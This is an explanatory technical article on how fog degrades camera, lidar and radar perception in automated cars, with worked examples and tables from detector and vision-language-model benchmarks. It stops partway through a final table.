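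In a 2024 study of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, Kang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with +2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The models guessed more and more on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained when it scored 0. Both behaviours fit the rewards, because a random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 and worse than 0. The models started with the same knowledge in each case, so incentives clearly matter here, though they may not be the only cause.

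The argument also applies to driving, with some adjustment. If a VLM is graded on questions about road scenes and "I can't tell in this fog" earns no credit, training will discourage that answer, just as it does for trivia questions. Object detectors have a milder version of this problem. Low-confidence phantom detections barely lower average precision, as Kayhan and colleagues noted, and extra boxes at the very bottom of the confidence ranking may even raise it if one of them happens to contain a real object. Researchers who select detectors by this score therefore have no reason to prefer one that outputs no box when the evidence is weak. The confidence threshold determines how many of the extra boxes reach the planner.

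### How far to trust a detection when pedestrians are rare

Even a detector with low error rates can be wrong about half the time it reports a pedestrian, because on most roads there is usually nobody in the car's path. Suppose pedestrians are in the path in 0.1% of camera frames. In clear weather, the detector reports 90% of them and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the empty frames. The table gives the results per million frames for clear weather and two versions of fog. In the first version, false alarms become more common. In the second, the detector becomes more likely to output "background", so real and false detections both become rarer. All the rates are invented for illustration.

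| Per million frames | Clear weather | Fog with more false alarms | Fog with drift to background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 2% | 0.05% |
| Frames with a real pedestrian reported | 900 | 600 | 600 |
| Frames with a pedestrian missed | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Frames with a phantom | 999 | 19,980 | 500 |
| Share of detections that are right | 47% | 3% | 55% |

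The last row follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule. The odds that a detection is real equal the prior odds, 1 to 999, multiplied by the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate. In clear weather that ratio is 900, so the odds are a little under even. In the first kind of fog it is 30, so the odds are about 3 to 100. For 90% confidence in a detection, the ratio must be about 9,000, or higher if pedestrians are rarer.

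Suppose engineers have calibrated the detector in clear weather, so that it attaches an average confidence of 47% to its detections. If it still reports 47% in the first kind of fog, only 3% of its detections are correct. Temperature scaling cannot fix this with a single setting, because the same score would have to mean a 47% chance of being correct in clear weather and a 3% chance in this fog. In the second kind of fog, the old confidence is nearly correct for the pedestrians on the list, but a frame with an empty list is four times as likely as in clear weather to contain a real person.

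Engineers usually require a detection to persist over several frames before the car acts on it. At 20 frames per second, a million frames is about 14 hours of driving, and a car that braked for 999 false detections in that time would be unusable even in clear weather. Requiring persistence removes random flickers, but it is less effective against fog, because the mist or signpost that caused the error in one frame is generally still there in the next.

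A car should still respond to a 3% chance that a person is ahead. If hitting someone is a thousand times worse than slowing down for no reason, the car should slow whenever the probability exceeds about 0.1%. An emergency stop with another car one second behind is much riskier, so it requires a much higher probability. The planner can choose correctly between the two responses only if the probability it receives is close to 3%, rather than the 47% that was right in clear weather.

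## What fog does to cameras, lidar and radar

How often a detector misses people in fog or reports people who aren't there depends first on what its sensors record. Fog's water droplets, roughly 1 to 40 micrometres across, scatter visible light and the near-infrared light of a lidar, but they hardly affect the much longer waves of a car's radar. As a result, a camera loses contrast and a lidar picks up echoes from the droplets, while a radar works almost as usual.

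### Lost contrast in camera images

Engineers usually describe fog in an image with the haze model, which treats each pixel as a mixture of light from the scene and light that the fog scatters into the camera:

$$I(x) = J(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\alpha d(x)}.$$

Here $J(x)$ is the pixel's brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, and $d(x)$ is the distance to whatever the pixel shows. The share of the scene's light that gets through, $t(x)$, shrinks with distance and with the extinction coefficient $\alpha$, which is larger in thicker fog. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) uses this model to make clear and foggy versions of the same simulated streets.

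Meteorologists express the thickness of fog as a distance. The meteorological optical range (MOR) is the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its value in clear air. Setting $e^{-\alpha \cdot \text{MOR}} = 0.05$ gives

$$\text{MOR} = \frac{\ln 20}{\alpha}.$$

At an MOR of 50 metres, $\alpha$ is about 0.06 per metre. An object 30 metres away, where the two imaginary pedestrians stood, keeps about 17% of its contrast in a camera image. A lidar pulse crosses the same fog twice, so only $e^{-2\alpha d}$, or about 3% of it, survives the round trip.

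| MOR | Contrast left at 30 m | Lidar pulse left after a return trip to 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 84% | 70% |
| 165 m | 58% | 34% |
| 100 m | 41% | 17% |
| 50 m | 17% | 3% |
| 30 m | 5% | 0.3% |

Waymo's *A fog blog*, a 2021 post about the company's automated cars in San Francisco, describes an MOR of 500 metres as very foggy and 1,300 metres as not looking foggy at all. Researchers often simulate fog with an MOR of 50 metres, ten times as dense as Waymo's "very foggy", so their results may exaggerate the effects of fog on an ordinary foggy morning.

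Fog can make an object faint without erasing it from a camera image. Suppose a person in a dark coat stands against a pale wall, 30 metres from the camera, in fog with 50-metre visibility. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the person is 0.1, the wall 0.5 and the fog 0.8. Seen through the fog, the person's brightness becomes 0.68 and the wall's 0.75. In an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels, the gap between them shrinks from 102 levels to 17. The outline is weak but still there, so better training could help in this case.

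In the haze model, fog can only reduce contrast between surfaces at the same distance, but it can create contrast between surfaces at different distances. If a post 10 metres away and a hedge 30 metres away both have a brightness of 0.3, the post is hard to make out in clear weather. In the same 50-metre fog, the post's brightness rises to 0.53 and the hedge's to 0.72, so the post becomes a dark upright shape on a pale background, which a detector could mistake for a person.

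The model also leaves out water on the lens. Radecki, Campbell and Matzen (2016), in *All Weather Perception*, tested Skynet, Cornell University's automated car, in rain, snow and other conditions. Their camera detector could no longer recognise cars and pedestrians through a wet lens. Waymo says in its post that fog can also leave droplets on the sensors, and describes air puffers, wipers and water-repellent films to remove them.

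### Lidar echoes from empty air

In clear air, a lidar pulse produces one sharp echo from the object it hits. In fog, droplets along the way also return light, an effect called backscatter. The physical model that most later simulations use comes from Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*. They add the two echoes together:

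$$P_{\text{fog}}(R) = e^{-2\alpha R_0}\,P_{\text{clear}}(R) + P_{\text{soft}}(R),$$

where $R$ is distance from the sensor and $R_0$ the distance to the object. The first term is the clear-weather echo, weakened by the double crossing. The second is the light from the droplets between the sensor and the object. Its strength depends on a backscatter coefficient $\beta$, and it has no simple formula, so the researchers compute it numerically.

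The echo from each layer of droplets is proportional to $e^{-2\alpha R}/R^2$, so it weakens with distance. But within the first metre or two, the receiver's field of view does not fully overlap the laser beam. The fog echo therefore peaks a few metres from the sensor, and the peak stays nearly the same whether the next solid object is 20 or 60 metres away.

The object's own echo weakens rapidly with distance. Even in clear air, a person 30 metres away returns one ninth as much light as the same person at 10 metres. In fog with an MOR of 50 metres, the drop between the same two distances is 11 times greater, or about a hundredfold. At some distance the object's echo falls below the peak of the fog echo, as Hahner and colleagues show for a target at 30 metres.

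When fog returns a stronger echo than a person does, a lidar that reports only the strongest echo records a point in the fog a few metres ahead and no point on the person. Fog can therefore contribute to phantoms and missed detections at the same time, because a false point can replace a real one.

Some lidars can also report the last echo, which should come from the solid object behind the fog. Hahner and colleagues found that in real foggy recordings from one such sensor, the Velodyne HDL-64E, the last echoes contained fewer false points than the strongest ones, but still a significant number. Presumably the object's echo was sometimes too weak for the sensor to register, so the last echo it recorded came from the fog.

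*Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an object's echo is among the strongest a lidar receives in fog. The cars were parked 10 to 20 metres from the lidar, with a bank of machine-made fog in between. The sensor stored the full signal for each pulse, whereas an ordinary lidar stores at most the two or three strongest peaks. When fog cut the cars' echoes to between 40% and 70% of their clear-air strength, the car produced the strongest peak for 26% of the rays that should have hit it, and one of the top three for 66%. When the echoes fell below 40%, the figures were 12% and 35%. In the second case, a lidar that stored three echoes per pulse would still miss about two thirds of the car's surface.

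That second condition is not extreme, since even fog with an MOR of 100 metres would weaken the echo from a car 15 metres away to about 40% of its clear-air strength. However, the small, dense banks that a fog machine makes may return more light than natural fog does for the same loss of signal. The scenes also contained cars but no pedestrians, and a lidar gets far fewer points from a pedestrian than from a car, even in clear air.

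In FogDrive's simulated fog, which uses Hahner and colleagues' equations, the lidar returned almost nothing from beyond 36 metres when the meteorological optical range (MOR) was 50 metres. A car travelling at 72 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. That leaves 11 metres, or about half a second, to detect a person and start braking.

The number of false points in a simulation depends heavily on the value of $\beta$. Hahner and colleagues set it to 0.046/MOR. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (Shinde, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) calculated it from droplet sizes and got values 18 times as high for strong fog and 23 times as high for moderate fog. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, because common formulas for scattering by droplets give a value $4\pi$ (about 12.6) times the one a lidar equation needs. Even so, two simulations with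 the same visibility can produce different numbers of false points, so simulated phantom rates are less trustworthy than simulated losses of range.

### Where the false points gather

False points appear mainly where the lidar's beam has nothing solid nearby to hit. In one real scene from Hahner and colleagues, a hill rises on the left of the road and open ground lies beyond a guardrail on the right. The fog produced false points only on the right, because on the left the hill's echo was stronger than the fog's.

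Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases*, built the same equations into CARLA, a driving simulator. SOTIF, or safety of the intended functionality, is the branch of safety engineering that deals with hazards in systems where nothing has broken. At an open junction with 50-metre visibility, false points formed a ring around the car. A building on the right removed that side of the ring. When the car drove uphill, its forward beams pointed into the air, and the false points gathered directly in front of it.

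The researchers then ran PV-RCNN, a widely used lidar detector, on these point clouds. As the fog thickened, the detector's range for cars shrank. In the thickest fog, it also reported nonexistent vehicles and pedestrians near the lidar. The false points were close to the lidar too, so uniform fog and a lidar alone are unlikely to explain two phantom pedestrians 30 metres ahead. A compact, denser patch of mist at that distance or a misread camera image is more plausible.

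Li and colleagues found that reflections from standing water made a driving system report obstacles that weren't there, most often at night and in fog. On wet streets, Skynet's lidar placed some objects too far away because the beam had bounced off the road on the way.

### From a cloud of points to a tracked person

A few stray points don't make a car brake. Software first has to group them into an object and keep that object alive from one scan to the next. In a traditional system this takes four steps:

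1. Clustering groups points that lie close together. Skynet discarded points within 0.3 metres of the ground and grouped the rest by their horizontal spacing. A car-sized cluster needed at least seven points, one of them more than a metre above the ground.
2. Box fitting gives the cluster a position and a size.
3. Classification assigns a type. Skynet searched for people with a filter that responds to a dense group of points with empty space around it.
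4. Tracking matches clusters across scans, estimates their speed and becomes more confident as they persist.

None of these steps tests whether the points come from something solid. A small, isolated cloud of droplets fits the description of a person fairly well, but an even ring of fog points around the car does not, which is another reason to expect phantoms from uneven fog.

On cold days during Skynet's drives around Ithaca, New York, exhaust gas and steam from street vents condensed into plumes that returned lidar echoes, even when they were barely visible to a person or a camera. In one recording, a car waited at a traffic light with a plume behind it, and the software grouped the two together. When the light turned green, the car pulled away and the plume stayed behind. Within two seconds, the software had marked the plume as both a person-sized and a car-sized object.

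Snow thrown up by a moving car had a worse effect. The tracker followed dozens of phantom objects spread over several car lengths and failed to track the real car reliably. The camera showed the car clearly, and the radar was unaffected.

The tracker's arithmetic helps to explain why persistence is weak protection. In clear weather, 55% of Skynet's person-sized clusters were really people, and most of the errors were signs, fence posts and telephone poles. Radecki and colleagues calculated that 1.2 seconds of consistent person-sized clusters, or 15 scans, would raise the confidence to 95%. This matches a calculation that treats every scan as independent evidence with odds of 55 to 45:

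$$\left(\frac{55}{45}\right)^{15} \approx 20,$$

and odds of 20 to 1 are a probability of about 95%. But fifteen scans of the same plume are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifteen, so the true probability could stay near 55% while the tracker's confidence keeps rising.

Newer systems often replace the first three steps with a neural network that takes in the point cloud and returns labelled boxes, but the problem remains. In *Detection of Condensed Vehicle Gas Exhaust in LiDAR Point Clouds*, Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2022), from Ulm University and BMW, recorded traffic in cold weather and ran PointRCNN, a neural detector, on the data. It drew boxes around some of the exhaust clouds. The researchers warn that these ghost objects can disturb sensor fusion and tracking. They show examples but don't report how often the detector made this mistake.

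Their remedy relies on exhaust floating above the ground and reflecting little light. The method searches behind vehicles, and where exhaust has recently appeared, for points with less than 1% of the sensor's maximum reflectivity and a gap beneath them. On the team's own recordings, it found 75% of the exhaust points, and 92% of the points it flagged were exhaust. Using the same reflectivity limit in fog would be risky, because a person's echo may also be very faint. The gap beneath the cloud is a safer clue, as long as the lidar can still detect a person's legs.

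Lidar can also produce ghosts from glass. When a pulse bounces off glass and then hits a person, the lidar places a mirror image of the person behind the glass. In tests with ordinary lidar processing, *Ghost-FWL* (2026) found that a detector reported 67.9% of these ghost reflections as pedestrians. Fog points rarely resemble a person as closely, so the rate in fog should be much lower, but a detector will probably still mistake a cluster for a pedestrian if it happens to have a person's size and outline.

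### What radar adds

A car's radar typically works at 77 GHz, with a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. That is at least a hundred times the diameter of a fog droplet, and particles that small relative to the wavelength scatter very little of the signal. Lidar uses wavelengths of 0.9 or 1.55 micrometres, which are close to the diameter of the smallest droplets and much shorter than that of the largest, so fog scatters lidar light strongly. Panwar and colleagues therefore applied no fog effects to the radar data in FogDrive. This is reasonable, but because they assumed that fog doesn't affect radar, the dataset can't be used to test whether it does.

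Radar produces ghosts in any weather. *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026) lists unwanted echoes from road surfaces, guardrails and nearby vehicles, as well as ghosts from multipath, in which a wave bounces off more than one surface. If the echo from a car bounces off a guardrail on its way back, it takes longer and arrives from the wrong direction, so the radar reports a second car where there is none. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of radars that also measure height, adds interference and stray energy outside the antenna's main beam. It says radar often works better in bad weather than cameras or lidar do, but precipitation can still affect it.

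Fog doesn't cause these ghosts, but it can make them more influential if a car's software relies more on radar when the camera and lidar data get worse. The car may then act on a false radar echo that its software would have rejected with a clear camera image.

Radar is also less useful for detecting pedestrians than for detecting cars. Radecki and colleagues wrote in 2016 that radar typically could not detect pedestrians. Newer imaging radars have much finer resolution, which Waymo promotes in its 2021 post as a strength of its own sensor. However, the 2026 review still describes radar data as sparse and uneven.

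This limits how well radar can rule out a phantom pedestrian, because a missing radar detection is strong evidence only if the radar usually detects real people. Suppose the camera and lidar together leave a 50% chance that a person is ahead, and the radar detects nothing there. With an invented detection rate of 95% for real people, the chance drops to about 5%. With an invented rate of 30%, it drops only to about 41%, and the car still has to treat the person as real.

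In FogDrive, adding radar to a camera-and-lidar detector raised its average precision for vehicles by only 1.0 percentage points in light fog, 1.3 in moderate fog and 0.8 in dense fog. The gain was smallest in dense fog, which suggests that radar's immunity to fog was not its main contribution. The simulated radar faced forwards, covered only 43% of the vehicles within range, and gave no information about how strongly each object reflects, so a better radar might help more.

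### More missed objects than false ones

For cameras, FogDrive allows a direct comparison of missed vehicles and false detections. Panwar and colleagues trained YOLOv8, a common image detector, on clear images and tested it on foggy versions of new scenes. They report recall, the share of real vehicles it found, and precision, the share of its detections that were right. From these, one can estimate how many errors of each kind it makes per thousand real vehicles.

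| Fog | Recall | Precision | Vehicles missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 81% | 377 | 148 |
| Light (MOR 165 m) | 56% | 82% | 442 | 124 |
| Moderate (MOR 100 m) | 44% | 78% | 560 | 128 |
| Dense (MOR 50 m) | 25% | 69% | 747 | 114 |

In dense fog, the number of false detections, or phantoms, dropped by about a quarter. Precision still fell because correct detections dropped by a larger proportion. This resembles the drift towards "background" that one would expect from the work of Kang, Setlur and colleagues.

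The counts are approximate. A false detection can be a phantom, a badly placed box or a wrong label, and YOLOv8's standard scoring may use a different confidence threshold for each level of fog. The fog was simulated and uniform, and the dataset has no pedestrians. Patchy fog, headlight glare and wet lenses could raise the number of phantoms.

Lidar recordings in real fog support the same conclusion, though less directly. Hahner and colleagues tested a PV-RCNN detector trained in clear weather. Its average precision for cars at moderate difficulty fell from 77% in clear weather to 70% in light fog and 46% in dense fog. They then removed every point that did not appear in both the strongest and the last echoes, since such points were almost certainly noise. This raised average precision in dense fog by only 0.2 percentage points for cars and 1.2 for pedestrians. If false points had caused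 most of the drop, removing many of them should have helped more. But the filter can't remove false points that appear in both sets of echoes, and average precision is not very sensitive to low-confidence phantoms.

Li and colleagues searched for dangerous situations in simulated fog with 30-metre visibility, using Apollo, an open-source driving system. In four of the six cases they describe, Apollo hit something it had failed to detect: a truck, a pedestrian and two cars. Apollo detected one of the cars at a distance but lost it as it entered the ring of false points. It missed the truck because false points overlapped with the truck's own, and there was no collision when the researchers replaced the truck with a lower vehicle. In a fifth case, false points at a tunnel entrance merged with the stone wall into one large obstacle, and Apollo's car stood still for a long time. The sixth was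 a planning and localisation error. These are selected examples, not a sample of ordinary driving, so they are little guide to how common each error is.

The clearest exception to this pattern comes from the same study. When the researchers replaced Apollo with Autoware, another open-source system, it consistently reported fog as obstacles whenever visibility fell below 100 metres, and they gave up testing it. Both systems drove in the same simulator with the same model of fog, yet most of the Apollo examples were missed obstacles. The physics of fog determines which points reach the software, but the software's rules for grouping and accepting those points can determine whether it misses a real obstacle or reports a false one.

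Neither this study nor the newer measurements show how often phantom pedestrians occur in natural fog. Ikeda and colleagues have labelled fog echoes in 7,527 real frames, but they have not yet published results from running object detectors on those frames.

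## Tests of detectors and vision-language models on degraded images

Labelled recordings of natural fog are scarce, so researchers usually simulate it. They take labelled driving images, add fog, blur, darkness or noise at set strengths, and run the same model on the clean and degraded versions. The scene is identical in both, so any change in the output must come from the degradation, apart from randomness in the model. The labels also stay correct when the added fog completely hides a pedestrian, whereas a person labelling a real foggy photograph couldn't see that pedestrian.

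### Detectors and average precision

Earlier benchmarks of this kind tested object detectors. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 27 kinds of corruption, including weather, sensor noise and misaligned sensors. Such tests showed that detectors lose accuracy on degraded data, and that the loss varies widely with the type of corruption.

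*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, by Xie, Kong and colleagues, tests two camera-only 3D object detectors in simulated fog and snow. Fog reduced the mean average precision of BEVFormer from 41.6% to 31.6% and that of DETR3D from 34.9% to 30.5%. Snow reduced them to 6.2% and 5.0%. Which condition does more harm depends on how strong the programmers made each effect, so these figures don't mean that fog is safer than snow.

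They also don't reveal whether the detectors missed more objects or reported more phantoms. To compute average precision, researchers sort all detections by confidence and go down the list. In its simplest form, for $n$ real objects,

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the share of detections that are right at the point in the list where object $i$ turns up, or zero if it never does. Mean average precision is the average of this score over the types of object.

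Suppose ten pedestrians are present. One detector finds five of them and reports nothing else, so five of the $P_i$ are 1, five are 0, and its average precision is 50%. A second detector finds all ten but ranks a phantom just above each of them. Its precision at each pedestrian is 1/2, 2/4, 3/6 and so on, so its average precision is also 50%. A fall of ten points in fog could therefore come from missed pedestrians or from phantoms, so the separate counts from FogDrive, which show many more misses and slightly fewer false detections, are more informative than most benchmark scores.

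### DriveBench

Xie and colleagues presented DriveBench, a question-and-answer benchmark for vision-language models, at the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2025. They chose 200 moments from nuScenes, a collection of recordings from cars with six cameras, and made 15 degraded versions of each image. With the clean originals, that gives 200 × 6 × 16 = 19,200 images. The benchmark has 20,498 question-answer pairs, but the main scores come from the 1,261 that are ordinary driving questions. The other 19,237 concern the degradation or mention it.

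Five of the corruptions imitate weather and lighting: brightness, darkness, fog, snow and rain. Two imitate water or an obstacle on the lens, three imitate a failing camera, two imitate motion blur, and three imitate data transmission errors. There is also a text-only condition, in which the model receives the question with completely black images.

The questions cover four tasks: perception (what is on the road and how it is moving), prediction (which objects will matter next), planning (what the car could safely do) and behaviour (the car's own speed and steering). GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, graded the answers from 0 to 100 by comparing them with reference texts. On multiple-choice questions, half of the points were for the right choice and half for the explanation.

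Each cell below gives the score with clean images, the average over the 15 corruptions, and the score with black images. The scores are from the 2025 paper, and most of the models now have newer versions.

| Model | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48 / 38 / – | – | – | 70 / 54 / – |
| GPT-4o | 35 / 35 / 36 | 51 / 50 / 49 | 76 / 75 / 73 | 45 / 44 / 50 |
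| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 23 / 23 / 22 | 22 / 18 / 15 | 29 / 32 / 32 | 14 / 14 / 15 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 23 / 23 / 22 | 37 / 38 / 24 | 34 / 35 / 39 | 33 / 32 / 33 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 / 20 / 14 | 35 / 36 / 28 | 45 / 44 / 28 | 48 / 39 / 12 |
| InternVL2 8B | 32 / 33 / 34 | 46 / 38 / 49 | 53 / 55 / 35 | 55 / 41 / 20 |
| Phi-3 | 23 / 24 / 28 | 40 / 37 / 23 | 60 / 61 / 47 | 45 / 45 / 28 |
| Phi-3.5 | 28 / 28 / 28 | 45 / 38 / 5 | 32 / 28 / 46 | 38 / 49 / 39 |
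| Oryx 7B | 17 / 16 / 18 | 48 / 47 / 13 | 54 / 56 / 48 | 34 / 34 / 24 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 29 / 28 / 35 | 38 / 40 / 38 | 57 / 55 / 42 | 49 / 48 / 54 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 30 / 27 / 18 | 49 / 43 / 6 | 61 / 63 / 53 | 51 / 50 / 39 |
| DriveLM (tuned for driving) | 17 / 16 / 9 | 44 / 40 / 5 | 69 / 68 / 65 | 43 / 40 / 28 |
| Dolphins (tuned for driving) | 10 / 11 / 11 | 33 / 30 / 40 | 53 / 54 / 61 | 9 / 8 / 12 |

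Degradation lowered the score by more than five points in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and task. In 18 of the 48, the model scored higher with black images than with clean ones. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models often build plausible answers from general knowledge and the wording of the question. This explanation fits GPT-4o well, but not every model. Without images, the scores of Phi-3.5 and the larger Qwen2-VL fell drastically on prediction, as did LLaVA-NeXT's on behaviour. A few of the black-image scores are doubtful. Phi-3's score for behaviour, for instance, is 28 in the paper and 41 in its supplement.

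In the supplement, Xie and colleagues report results for fog alone on 200 multiple-choice questions about whether an object, identified by its camera and coordinates, is going ahead, turning left or turning right. People's accuracy fell from 93% on clean images to 33% in fog, while GPT-4o's went from 59% to 61%. LLaVA-NeXT's dropped from 55% to 44%, but ten of the twelve models stayed within three points of their clean score. The human figures are rough because they come from only 15 of the 200 moments, but a fall that large is hard to attribute to chance.

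Fog could do little to lower the models' scores because the models barely used the images, not because they could see through fog that people couldn't. "Going ahead" is the right answer to half of these questions, and both LLaVA-1.5 models scored exactly 50% in every condition because they always chose it. GPT-4o scored 59.5% with black images, slightly more than with clean ones. The questions give the object's coordinates, which help because an object in the middle of the front camera's view is probably going straight ahead. When the researchers marked the object with a red box instead of giving its coordinates, and then blacked out the image, the smaller Qwen2-VL dropped from 56.5% to exactly 50%.

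Some sample answers mention people the model could not have seen. In one planning question, the correct action was to keep going at the same speed. Qwen2-VL 72B, with no image, guessed that the object at the given coordinates was a pedestrian or something stationary, and recommended slowing down or stopping. The grader gave this answer 77 points. With the image, the same model mistook the object for a stop sign and scored 43.

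In another example, simulated water on the lens hid most of the scene, and most of the models' answers mentioned pedestrians and traffic signals that were not visible. The reference answer for that scene includes a cyclist and a red light, so the models were partly right without having evidence. A test that only compares answers with what was on the road would not count this as a hallucination.

When asked to name the type of corruption, LLaVA-1.5 7B recognised weather and lighting effects 70% of the time, but it still answered "going ahead" to questions about motion. Xie and colleagues also reworded the motion questions to mention the corruption. When the questions mentioned fog, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 9 points and LLaVA-NeXT's by 14, partly because the models more often replied that they could not tell. The benchmark marks that reply as wrong, though it would often be the better answer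 in a car approaching a fog bank. Kalai and colleagues describe the same grading problem for language models.

### How a model passed without looking

DriveBench is a rebalanced selection from DriveLM-nuScenes, an older dataset in which "going ahead" is by far the most common answer to the motion questions. The supplement shows the effect of this imbalance on DriveLM-Agent, a model its developers had fine-tuned on that dataset. With normal images, it answered 95.6% of the original perception questions correctly. It still answered 90.7% correctly when Xie and colleagues replaced everything it had extracted from the images with zeros. Random choice would have given 27.6%.

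Fine-tuning had taught the model which answer was usually right, and the same answer was usually right in the test, so the test could not detect the problem. On behaviour questions, which have more varied answers, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 35.9% without visual information. On the more balanced DriveBench questions, DriveLM scored 40% with clean images and 23% with black ones.

A benchmark with mostly empty roads would have a similar flaw, because a model that always answered "no pedestrians" would score well and appear perfectly robust to fog.

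### Separate rates for phantoms and misses

The DriveBench grades, like average precision, combine different errors in one number. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, published in January 2026, use three separate rates. Let $C_{\text{gt}}(x_i)$ be the set of object types really present in image $i$, and $C_{\text{vlm}}(\tilde{x}_i)$ the set that the model mentions when given the degraded copy. The hallucination rate is the average share of mentioned types that are not there:

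$$\text{HR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|C_{\text{vlm}}(\tilde{x}_i) \setminus C_{\text{gt}}(x_i)|}{|C_{\text{vlm}}(\tilde{x}_i)| + \epsilon}.$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when the model mentions nothing. The critical omission rate is the share of images in which the model leaves out at least one safety-critical type that is present, such as pedestrians, cyclists or traffic signs:

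$$\text{COR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[C_{\text{crit}}(x_i) \nsubseteq C_{\text{vlm}}(\tilde{x}_i)\right].$$

The researchers measured the safety misinterpretation rate by asking whether it was safe to proceed and calculating the share of answers that differed from a reference label.

For example, a street photograph might contain cars, a bus and a traffic light. Given a blurred copy, a model mentions a car, a traffic light, a pedestrian and a bicycle. The pedestrian and the bicycle are not in the scene, so the hallucination rate for this image is 2/4, or 0.5. If the scene also contained a traffic sign that the model did not mention, the whole image would count as a critical omission, however good the rest of the description.

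The hallucination rate compares types of object and ignores their number and position. If one real pedestrian is on the pavement and the model reports two nonexistent ones in the lane, the rate is zero because the type "pedestrian" is present. The rate would therefore miss some of the nonexistent objects most likely to make a car brake.

Cheng and Li tested three models on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with a label for every pixel. CLIP and SigLIP match pictures with text, so they selected object types from a list, while Qwen2-VL wrote descriptions. The study covered low light, motion blur and a black rectangle over part of the picture, each at three strengths, but not fog. Each table cell gives the hallucination, critical omission and safety misinterpretation rates, in that order.

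| Images | CLIP | SigLIP | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.17 / 0.94 / 0.58 | 0.10 / 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.12 / 0.72 / 1.00 |
| Low light, mild | 0.17 / 0.94 / 0.60 | 0.12 / 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.10 / 0.74 / 1.00 |
| Low light, moderate | 0.23 / 0.94 / 0.68 | 0.14 / 0.88 / 0.76 | 0.11 / 0.62 / 0.98 |
| Low light, severe | 0.22 / 0.94 / 0.78 | 0.12 / 0.86 / 0.74 | 0.15 / 0.70 / 1.00 |
| Motion blur, mild | 0.19 / 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.17 / 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.12 / 0.68 / 1.00 |
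| Motion blur, moderate | 0.25 / 1.00 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.20 / 0.76 / 1.00 |
| Motion blur, severe | 0.23 / 0.96 / 0.36 | 0.13 / 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.17 / 0.86 / 1.00 |
| Black rectangle, small | 0.11 / 0.80 / 0.46 | 0.08 / 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.08 / 0.74 / 1.00 |
| Black rectangle, medium | 0.09 / 0.84 / 0.42 | 0.07 / 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.07 / 0.84 / 0.98 |
| Black rectangle, large | 0.12 / 0.84 / 0.32 | 0.06 / 0.78 / 0.88 | 0.09 / 0.78 / 0.98 |

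Omissions were already so common on clean images that degradation could hardly add to them. This is partly because the definition is strict. City streets usually contain several critical types, and leaving out any one of them counts as an omission. The safety column is least useful for Qwen2-VL. Its rate is close to 1 because only 2% to 22% of its replies contained a decision that the software could read, and the researchers counted the rest as failures. Cheng and Li don't state how many images they used, but nearly all the omission and safety rates are multiples of 0.02, which would fit a sample of about 50. Small differences in the table may therefore be due to chance.

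They also compared the three rates with the accuracy of semantic segmentation, in which a separate network assigns a type to every pixel. The usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), divides the area where prediction and label agree by the total area either covers, then averages the result over all types. The VLMs never received the segmentation, so its accuracy showed only how badly each corruption degraded the image for another vision system.

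CLIP's hallucination rate had little to do with how much the degradation harmed segmentation. Moderate motion blur and a medium rectangle lowered the mIoU of DeepLabV3+, one of three segmentation networks in the study, from 0.77 on clean images to 0.59 and 0.58 respectively. Yet CLIP's hallucination rate was 0.25 with the blur and 0.09 with the rectangle. Over all ten rows, the correlation between CLIP's hallucination rate and DeepLabV3+'s score works out at about −0.26. Cheng and Li found a moderate link for omissions and almost none for safety judgements.

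A black rectangle hides objects completely, while blur leaves shapes that a model can misread. That would explain the gap and suggests that moderate fog, which leaves faint outlines, should act more like blur. Nobody has yet tested this with these three rates.

### Which way fog tips a hazard warning

A workshop paper from the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026 did include fog. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, turned CLIP into a simple hazard detector. CLIP converts a picture and a phrase into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. Richards compared each picture with six hazardous phrases, such as "a pedestrian crossing the road", and five harmless ones, such as "a clear lane ahead". The hazard score of a picture $x$ is

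$$\text{score}(x) = \max_i s(x, h_i) - \max_j s(x, n_j),$$

where $s$ measures similarity, $h_1$ to $h_6$ are the hazardous phrases and $n_1$ to $n_5$ the harmless ones. A positive score counts as a warning. If a clear picture scores 0.26 for its best hazardous phrase and 0.27 for its best harmless one, there is no warning. Fog that lowers the second figure to 0.25 and leaves the first alone produces one, although nothing on the road has changed.

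Richards applied seven corruptions at five strengths to 2,000 photographs from BDD100K, a large collection of dash-camera recordings, and counted how often the verdict flipped.

| Corruption | All flips | From no hazard to hazard | From hazard to no hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
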